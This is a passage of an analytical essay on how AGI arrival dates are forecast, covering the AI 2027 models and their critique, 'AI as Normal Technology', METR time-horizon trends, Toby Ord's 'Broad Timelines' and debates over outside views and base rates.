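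Every predicted date for AGI that has passed was wrong, and defenders of outside views sometimes cite these failures as a base rate. But the failure rate would be perfect whether AGI was coming in 2030 or in 2300, because until AGI arrives, the only dates that can pass are those that were too early. Someone who said in 1970 that AGI would take until 2150 can't yet be shown to have been too late.

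The similarity between experts' and outsiders' predictions is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If experts had used special knowledge of how far away AGI was, their dates should have differed from those of outsiders. But the result is old, and the collection includes only people who chose to publish a date. Specialists in the 2020s also have working systems to study, which those in 1970 did not.

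The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The specialists put the probability at 9 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent. If he has affirmed it, the specialists will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that the specialists did (99 percent against 91 percent), so another four years without AGI would hardly help anyone choose between the two groups.

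## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, 2025–2026

In April 2025, two groups published sharply different accounts of AI's near future. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Two weeks later, by coincidence, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use the history of technology as a guide, comparing AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on society to be large but slow.

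80,000 Hours summarises the AI 2027 scenario, in which a fictional company builds an AI in 2026 that speeds up the company's research by 50 percent. By March 2027 the company has a superhuman programmer and runs 200,000 copies of it. A later system makes a year of progress each week, and humanity dies out unless people decide to slow down. None of the scenario's writers had 2027 as their midpoint estimate, but they thought it was a realistic date.

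### How the AI 2027 team reached its dates

The dates come from a separate document, *Timelines Forecast*, in which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. The company must also be able to use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A superhuman coder is not AGI, because it need not be able to choose what to research or do a lawyer's job, but Lifland and Jurkovic expect it to speed up later AI progress.

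Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model extends the trend in METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that AI can complete with a given reliability. In March 2025 the horizon at 80 percent reliability was 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and every 3.5 months since 2024, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

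They then had to decide how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Lifland thought six months of real work would be enough, but he set the threshold at ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people it timed were not top experts.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance, and Jurkovic 40 percent, that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. Both gave 10 percent to each doubling taking longer, and the rest to a constant pace. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

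T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's bar is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes and Lifland's about 16.

| Time each doubling takes | Jurkovic's bar (1.5 months) | Lifland's bar (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Always 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% more than the last | February 2031 | March 2039 |

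The table leaves out the months needed to make the superhuman coder cheap and fast, and AI's contribution to its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic account for that contribution by measuring the remaining distance in months of progress at the 2024 pace. As the simulated AI gets closer to a superhuman coder, each calendar month produces more of these months of progress.

The preferred model in the AI 2027 timelines forecast starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best humans on it, then add the time needed to close seven remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median gaps add up to 42.5 months, Jurkovic's to 32.6, and those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to 74.6. Part of the difference is the allowance for unforeseen problems,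 which was 5.5 months for Lifland, 3 for Jurkovic and 14.7 for FutureSearch.

This model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then used their judgment to adjust for factors outside the model, which moved their medians to 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch says in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that it added about a year because governments might intervene, and because companies might have setbacks and were not giving superhuman coders full priority.

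*Comments on AI 2027* includes an outside-view objection to forecasting by listing the gaps between a benchmark and real work. Forecasters who do this have a poor record, because closing the known gaps tends to reveal new ones. The reply in the same document is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, though it grants that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. Kahneman's curriculum team made a mistake similar to the forecasters' when it planned only for the chapters it could foresee.

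### titotal's attack on the models

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It mainly criticized the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

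A curve can break down eventually and still be a good approximation for a few years. But Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reason for choosing 10 percent and put no uncertainty on it, although it is one of the model's most important numbers.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate for the effect of such help was 3 to 30 percent. The cause was probably an error that Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder. With p as the fraction of the way there, they meant to calculate the speed as

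1 + 0.1 × 75ᵖ

but the code used 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ᵖ. Halfway there, the intended formula gives 1.87 and the code gave 3.06. For dates in the past p is negative, and the code's figure falls below 1, as though AI had once held research back. The intended formula never does. The error had moved the median about nine months too early, and titotal had found its symptom with a simple comparison against the past.

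Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores that reached top human performance in 2026, but the simulation never used the curve. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The document did list these ranges, as titotal later acknowledged, but a reader could easily have thought that the curve produced them. A graph that the AI 2027 team had shared widely did not come from the model either.

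Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. They defended using judgment where data are lacking, and called their model the "least bad" one. Lifland had already revised it in May, which moved his two median dates for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030. The revised versions still put the chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 at roughly 25 to 40 percent.

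Other readers disagreed about how much the flaws matter. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* accuses titotal of sometimes demanding too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the technical criticism but argues that a flawed model can still be useful to decision-makers. A third reader thought the technical details were free parameters that the team had tuned to fit its intuitions. Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent, and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

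That concession seems right. The model is a useful record of what a few well-informed people believed and a check that those beliefs are consistent, but it is much weaker evidence than its simulations suggest. It is harder to tell from the critique whether the dates were too early, because apart from the nine-month error, most of the faults titotal found are unsupported choices, and better-supported ones could move the date either way.

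### How slow change follows from earlier technologies

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products. Finally, the products spread through society, which may require new norms, laws and kinds of organisation. Each stage has its own speed limit, which is lowest where mistakes are dangerous.

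The standard historical example is factory electrification. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. In slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan applies the same reasoning to AI. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

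Most of this argument concerns AI's effects, not AGI's arrival. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor state that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They also say that readers who had warmed to their view after a disappointing OpenAI release had misunderstood it, because a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either.

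Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers are nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, and they have found more unsolved research problems on the way there than they expected. They also think people may not know AGI has been built, even afterwards. But they don't give a date or a probability distribution for its arrival. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting something very like AGI within a few decades, and objects that "normal" is then the wrong word. Whether or not that reading is right, people who cite *AI as Normal Technology* as a forecast of late AGI are adding a claim that its argument doesn't need.

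Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the AI 2027 scenario, combines the two positions. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He then estimates how long after that AI will take to do half of those jobs in practice. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. AI has spread faster so far, so he halves that to a median of 10 years. He is adjusting an ordinary outside view, much as Kahneman recommends, and his estimate puts the economic effects well over a decade away.

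Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens while AGI is spreading. His median estimate is that AI will take four years to go from ordinary professional ability to well beyond the best human experts. On that timeline, superhuman systems would probably exist before AGI had finished spreading. The history of computers in offices would then be a poor guide to how fast superhuman systems spread.

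### Whether "normal" assumes the answer

Every technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison needed people to redesign their work around it. If AI needs this too, slow change follows almost automatically. But the dispute is largely about whether AI will be able to do the redesigning itself, and calling it a normal technology seems to assume that it won't.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", but add that opposing worldviews can each look that way to the people who hold them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens complains that they claim to be stating a worldview but then defend particular propositions. One reader asked what could refute the view if a technology can count as normal whether its adoption is fast or slow and its harms are large or small.

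"AI as Normal Technology" makes a stronger argument than an analogy would because it names specific obstacles. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Hospitals have malpractice liability and professional codes. In law, better tools may just lead both sides to produce more documents. A smarter AI would not remove these obstacles by improving its own design, and a critic can examine each one without deciding whether AI resembles electricity.

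Some of the obstacles are weaker than others. Alexander points out that a firm adopting computers had to hire technicians and security experts and buy specialist software, while an AGI could do that work itself and train the staff. He thinks regulation is a stronger obstacle, and it accounts for much of his probability that the delay will exceed three years and almost all of his probability that it will exceed ten. The historical comparison therefore works better for regulated institutions such as hospitals than for businesses that need no permission to automate.

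The history of technology adoption is least useful for predicting progress inside an AI company. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the role of the laboratory as the main difference between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology. In AI 2027, superintelligence is developed in a laboratory in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on real users trying products, so slow adoption also slows research. If researchers can build AGI mostly from computer experiments, the history of adoption is little help in predicting when it will arrive. In a conversation that O'Reilly published, Narayanan said that even recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to slow diffusion. He and Kapoor are a little more cautious in their guide, where a footnote acknowledges that they are more likely to be wrong if researchers achieve recursive self-improvement.

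### The missing reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier criticized other people's forecasts for lacking a reference class. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that governments should not rely on numerical estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record nor an accepted theory to work from, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their probabilities as just personal judgments expressed as numbers.

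They acknowledged that similarity is a matter of degree, and considered possible reference classes including extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They rejected these because none shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

This seems right, but it applies equally to electricity. The electrification of factories can't show that superintelligence is far off, any more than the industrial revolution can show whether it is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that they use history to forecast the spread of AI products, which does have a reference class, because firms have adopted many new technologies and the habits and laws that slowed adoption still exist. That reply defends their forecast as long as AI remains a tool that firms have to fit into their work, but it doesn't defend any claim about when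 AGI will arrive or what happens afterward.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability, but they still advise governments to prepare for AI much as they would for other powerful technologies, and to avoid drastic intervention. That advice makes sense only if something like AI 2027 is fairly unlikely, or if the same policies would cope with it. They argue that resilience, meaning the ability to absorb unexpected shocks, is useful in many possible futures. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for the extreme ones, and if it rejects an explicit probability it will rely on an unstated one, as Davidson argued about sceptics of his prior.

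The objection also counts against AI 2027. Nobody has seen automated researchers speed up AI research, so the team had no past cases from which to estimate the effect and had to rely on judgment. Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer saying so in December 2025.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon measurements are the best data in the dispute, but both sides need an argument about mechanism to get from them to a date for AGI. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project jokes that a straight line is a great place for a forecast to start. Predicting where the line goes next is harder. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon, while the other reached only a few months.

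Lifland and Jurkovic chose between such curves by thinking about what long tasks require. They suggested that getting from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as getting from one hour to one week, because it calls for fewer new skills. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can often do a week's job with tutorials but a year's job takes experience, and an AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Lifland answered that the original argument is strongest for extremely long tasks, since the step from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier than the step from one day to ten. No one has measured how hard any of these steps are.

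Critics also disagree about whether the trend already includes AI's help to researchers. Some expect the trend to steepen as AI does more of the work. Others reply that programmers have used AI for years, so its effect should already show in the data. That would be a good objection if the help had been large, but an effect of 3 to 30 percent would be hard to see in 11 data points, and it could still grow.

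The choice of tasks raises the reference class problem again. METR mostly uses software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. One commenter argued that time horizons for forecasting, writing or graphic design would follow a drastically different curve. Anyone who uses METR's trend to predict when AI will automate research assumes that these tasks are a fair sample of research work, but METR never intended them to be one.

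Recent time-horizon measurements have been high. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimates that the length of tasks AI completes half the time has doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent reliability and three hours and six minutes at 80 percent.

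The 80 percent figure allows a rough check of Lifland and Jurkovic's model, which started at 15 minutes a year earlier. A seven-month doubling time would have produced 49 minutes. Their constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 95 minutes, and their accelerating curve gives 115, before any allowance for help from AI. The measured figure of 186 minutes exceeded all three. This favours the team over anyone who expected the slower long-run trend to return. It doesn't confirm the accelerating curve, because a constant doubling time of about 3.3 months fits the two readings just as well.

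In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling choice that had inflated recent time horizons, lowering them by as much as 20 percent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it said that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The measurements have therefore become least reliable as the horizons approach the lengths that matter for the forecast.

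Even a perfect measurement of the current time horizon would leave a wide range of dates. Starting from a horizon of three hours and six minutes in March 2026, a doubling time of 89 days reaches Jurkovic's threshold in September 2027, while a doubling time of 196 days reaches Lifland's around the end of 2032. The difference comes entirely from how much of the past trend to extrapolate and how long a horizon to require.

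### How the two positions have fared

Progress in 2025 was slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for that year, the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By simple proportion, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder would become 35, which moves it from March 2027 to early 2028. (The scenario was faster than the team's median forecasts, so horizons could beat the model while events fell behind the story.)

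The team's medians have moved in both directions. It released a new model at the end of 2025 and now forecasts an "automated coder", a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. An AI company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 at the start of 2026. By April it was mid-2028, according to gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*. AI Productivity (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's newer measurements and unexpectedly fast progress in coding. A change of about a year and a half in one quarter is reasonable if the evidence was strong enough, but it is also a reason not to rely heavily on any single edition of the forecast.

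Alexander sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's, partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons". He also leaves some probability for very late AGI because smart people like Narayanan and Kapoor think it possible. Here Alexander is deferring to people rather than counting cases, which is the looser sense of "outside view" and what Lewis would call modesty.

Evidence on adoption mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) finds that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The factory comparison would suggest this pattern of adoption rising faster than results. The main evidence on the other side is AI companies' revenue, which Alexander notes has grown faster than computer companies'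 revenue did at the same stage.

Some of the guide's evidence held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasized that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose its reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after the models' release. They also reported that OpenAI then "bumped up their use dramatically" by having ChatGPT select the model automatically. A product change can remove this kind of barrier much faster than a company can rebuild a factory.

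It is harder to tell how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. The bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe explain this gap well. The result is less informative about AI laboratories, where researchers write code to run experiments and don't need customers to download it.

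Both sides have conceded some points. Kokotajlo accepts that his earlier scenario, from 2021, was largely wrong about AI's social effects, although it was strikingly accurate about the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias. They now think the feeling has a real cause, which is that new abilities reach everyone at once, and that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

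When the AI 2027 team asked Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. This is one of their few predictions with a date, and it can be checked at the same time as the AI 2027 scenario. Even then, it may not be clear which view is right, because a company could have an automated coder by December 2027 while most offices, hospitals and courts still worked much as before.

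## Ord's "Broad Timelines" and what humility implies about dates, 2026

People on both sides of the AI 2027 dispute admit that they don't know when AGI will arrive. Critics of outside views object that people often say nobody can know the date, then plan as if AGI were decades away, as though a late date were the humble one. This charge of false modesty differs from Yudkowsky's in 2017, which was about deferring to other people.

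*The practical value of flawed models* criticizes titotal, who had urged people to make plans that would hold up under "extreme uncertainty" about AI. It argues that extreme uncertainty implies a non-negligible chance of AGI in our lifetimes, and that a lower estimate is too confident that AGI won't come. But predicting an early date isn't automatically humble either. Many people in AI now treat a date within ten years as the default and expect anyone who predicts a later one to argue for it.

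### The distribution Ord recommends

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. The research organisation Forethought ran the essay in its newsletter.

Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to have their effect before AI reaches it. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10 percent chance on either side.

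Ord thinks there isn't enough evidence to date AGI's arrival precisely. Well-informed people from different fields have disagreed about it for years, and a forecaster with a narrow range of dates has to assume that her peers rarely judge the question better than she does. Many of those peers are also very unsure. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

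The appeal to disagreement is a form of epistemic modesty, so it depends on whom one counts as a peer. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord gives reasons for broad timelines that don't have this problem. AI systems keep going from poor to nearly perfect scores on benchmarks, but nobody knows whether they have one more layer of ability to master or ten. Nobody knows what point on METR's trend would correspond to AGI, either.

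Ord also expects growth in computing power to slow, because some of it came from companies spending more and diverting existing chip capacity to AI, which they can't do indefinitely. The biggest recent gains were in mathematics and coding, where AI can learn by trial and error because answers are easy to check. To learn to run a cafe the same way, an AI might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

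Not knowing how many benchmarks remain is a reason for a wide distribution. Slower growth in computing and the shortage of checkable answers are reasons for a later median, but they depend on claims about what drives AI progress, which could be wrong. Ord's humility therefore explains the width of his distribution better than it explains his choice of 2038.

Ord also warns against reducing a distribution to one year. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27 percent chance that AGI would arrive by then. By Ord's reading, the same distribution gives 28 percent to the current US presidential term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after that and 24 percent to all later terms. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65 percent of the probability.

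### What widening does to a forecast

A worked example shows why uncertainty by itself doesn't favour a late date. Suppose a forecaster's median wait is 12 years, the same as Ord's. Suppose also that her distribution is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. A wait of less than half the median is then exactly as likely as a wait of more than double the median. The probability of arrival within t years is

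Φ(ln(t/12) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and σ is the spread. Three years is a quarter of the median, and ln(1/4) is −1.39. With σ at 0.5, that puts three years 2.77 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, where only 0.3 percent of the probability remains. Doubling σ to 1.0 puts it 1.39 standard deviations below, and the probability rises to 8 percent.

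| Spread (σ) | Arrival within 3 years | Wait of more than 50 years | Peak of the distribution | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 9.3 years | 13.6 years |
| 1.0 | 8% | 8% | 4.4 years | 19.8 years |
| 1.5 | 18% | 17% | 1.3 years | 37.0 years |

The median stays at 12 years in every row. Greater uncertainty makes AGI more likely both within three years and after fifty. It also moves the peak earlier and the average later, which is why Kokotajlo's peak came two years before his median. People who think doubt favours a late date may have the average in mind, while those who stress that AGI could come very soon may be thinking of the peak.

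A forecaster could double the spread of her forecast and keep the chance of arrival within three years at 0.3 percent only by moving her median from 12 years to 48. That would be a new claim about how far away AGI is, and being uncertain would not justify it.

The example also supports the claim about lifetimes in *The practical value of flawed models*. A forecaster with a median of 100 years and a spread of 1.0 would still give AGI an 18 percent chance of arriving within 40 years. To get that chance below 1 percent with the same median, she would need a spread of about 0.39, which would mean being fairly sure that AGI will take between 60 and 165 years.

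A forecaster doesn't have to use a lognormal distribution, though, or widen it equally in both directions. When a reader asked Cotra how her biological anchors report might turn out to be wrong, she said she spent most of her energy looking for mistakes in inside-view arguments, because they were more likely to show which way to move the forecast. Outside-view considerations can conflict. The difficulty of forecasting is a reason to spread the probability out, which makes transformative AI very soon more likely. But predictions that something extraordinary will happen very soon have a bad track record, which is a reason to think it less likely.

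The reader suggested combining the two by widening the distribution but adding somewhat more weight to the late end. Cotra thought this was fair, and said she often made her distributions wider than felt reasonable. Ord's distribution has roughly this shape. A lognormal distribution with his median and his 10 percent chance of arrival within three years would reach its 90th percentile at 48 years, whereas his reaches it at 100. But the extra weight on late dates needs its own justification. In Cotra's exchange, that justification was the track record of dramatic predictions, which is empirical evidence that a critic can dispute.

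### Planning without a date

Ord thinks officials who hear that experts don't know the date are likely to make one of two mistakes. They may adopt whichever credible date suits them, or they may wait for the experts to agree, which probably won't happen until AI is already transforming the world. He compares the first mistake to that of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* adds that the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years away.

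The main implication for governments, academics and civil society is that they should do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. Ord says that people who already work on AI risk tend to make the opposite mistake. They may be planning as if AGI will arrive early, rather than just guarding against that possibility, and so neglecting work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or building a movement.

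Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its value. The loss is small enough that a book could still be the best option for someone well placed to write it. Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after considering them.

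A late arrival would also change which plans make sense. By 2035 the United States will have changed presidents at least once, and different companies may lead AI. American export controls may have helped China by giving it more than a decade to build its own chip industry. Ord therefore advises against tailoring plans closely to the present, and against statements that would discredit people worried about AI if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

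### Replies to Ord

One reader agreed that distributions should be wide, but still gave a 25 percent chance that AI could do all AI research and development within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. The reader thought most people should concentrate on short timelines because few people are preparing for AGI to arrive early, and if it does, the world will have changed less and the danger will be greater. The reader also thought that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if it comes soon.

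These numbers fit a lognormal distribution with a spread of about 1.03. Ord's median and his 10 percent chance of arrival within three years imply a spread of about 1.08. By this measure the two forecasts are almost equally uncertain, but Ord's median is 12 years and the other is 5. Part of that gap comes from the different milestones, because AI could automate its own research some time before it doubled the pace of all science and technology. The rest is a disagreement about AI that more humility on either side can't settle.

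The reader thought deferring to other experts would change little. It would widen the distribution slightly and move the median later, but also raise the chance of a very early date. Part of Ord's advice holds even on the reader's own figures. A five-year project would lose half its expected value instead of a fifth, but Ord points out that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

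Another reader doubted that acting on short timelines does little harm if AGI turns out to be far off. This reader said AI companies use the possibility that AGI is near to justify getting to the front of the field, and then push the technology forward. A third reader accepted Ord's thesis but denied that people concerned about AI are well prepared for an early arrival. This reader argued that too few of them are trying to delay it, and that people researching problems other than controlling AI usually assume there will be time to use the results.

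Several readers objected to Ord's definition of a transformed world, which he illustrates with three examples: AI could take over, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader thought the ability to take over might come years after the other two. Ord agreed that the examples are vague and could happen at different times, but he didn't know of a precise definition that would suit his purpose. For instance, a forecaster who asks when AI could replace 99 percent of remote jobs may end up studying the last 1 percent, which some employers might reserve for humans for legal reasons. This is a fair defence of the definition as a planning deadline. But because the definition is vague, some of the spread in a forecast may reflect uncertainty about what would count as transformative.

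### Alexander and Cowen on not knowing

The best-known argument over this kind of reasoning was about the danger from AI, not when it would arrive. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of a radical technology. Nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, and he thought the same was true of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as fairly unlikely.

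Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander said people had used it for years to dismiss short AI timelines, and that when nobody has any idea when something will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'".

Alexander considered several ways to make Cowen's argument work. If Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, he could make any outcome look improbable by inventing more alternatives. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, Alexander argued, listing dozens of peaceful reasons for its visit would not make an attack unlikely. If Cowen meant that inventions have a low base rate of killing everyone, a critic could point to early human species, which by Alexander's count wiped out their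 predecessors every time.

The point about inventing alternatives applies to dates. In the example with a 12-year median and a spread of 1.0, every specific year is improbable, since even the most likely one has only about a 5 percent chance, but the chance of arrival within 12 years is still 50 percent.

Alexander's summary is not quite fair to Cowen, who did not say that everything would be fine. Cowen expected AI to cause great upheavals, supported work on making it safe and had funded some of it. He argued for going ahead on the grounds that the long period of stability Americans had enjoyed would end anyway, "probably pretty soon", so a pause would also lead to an uncertain future, perhaps without AI's benefits. He was comparing two uncertain options, not treating ignorance as a sign of safety, and he was not defending a late date for AGI.

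The weak point in Cowen's Marginal Revolution post is his expectation that the good effects will considerably outweigh the bad, since someone who thinks nobody can predict the outcome needs a separate reason to expect that. A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* added that some effects are easier to predict than others. For example, engineers can warn that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* notes that Cowen responded and Alexander replied, partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood the original post.

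Alexander made a questionable claim of his own, that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. This can't work for dates. A person who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50 percent to AGI by 2030 and 50 percent to AGI by 2040, which leaves no chance of it arriving between 2030 and 2040. Ignorance alone is not a reason to expect AGI either early or late.

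### Defending a low base rate

A sceptic accused of false modesty would do best to stop appealing to humility. She can say that dramatic change is rare in any given few years, and that she is fairly confident it won't happen in the next few. That is a claim about the world, and it could justify a low probability of early arrival if she has data to support it.

One starting probability comes from the history of large economic changes. There have been two in roughly 10,000 years, farming and industry, which gives a 0.06 percent chance of another in any three-year period. Another starting probability comes from Davidson's simple formula, which counts years of failed AI research. With his preferred starting value and failures counted through the end of 2025, it gives AGI about a 0.8 percent chance of arriving in the next three years. Ord gives transformative AI 10 percent over a similar period.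 Someone who started at 0.8 percent could justify his figure only with evidence about fourteen times as likely if transformative AI is that close as if it isn't. Someone who started at 0.06 percent would need evidence about 185 times as likely.

The sceptic therefore has to defend both her base rate and her reading of the recent evidence. Some of that evidence has changed forecasts quickly. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a Redwood Research post about software engineering, raises the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. A change of that size fits evidence that is a little over twice as likely if such automation is near as if it is not. Three independent pieces of evidence that strong would together multiply the odds by about twelve.

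They would be much weaker evidence if they all came from tasks that a computer can check, since one improvement in training could explain them all. A sceptic could support her position by showing that AI is improving much more slowly at work whose results are expensive or slow to verify. If AI were improving almost as fast at that work, she would have to raise her estimate of the chance that AGI arrives in the next few years, however low her base rate was.

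## Dropping the term "outside view", and whether to average the two

A sceptic who says that AGI is unlikely to come soon "on the outside view" may have a base rate in mind, or may only mean that the idea sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo (2021) argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* that this ambiguity does enough harm to justify dropping the term. He wants forecasters to drop "inside view" as well, and to name the method they are using.

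Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 team, also criticizes the common practice of making one forecast from each view and averaging them with weights chosen by intuition. There are good arguments for combining forecasts, but they don't settle how to do it, and the choice of method can change the answer severalfold.

### What people call an outside view

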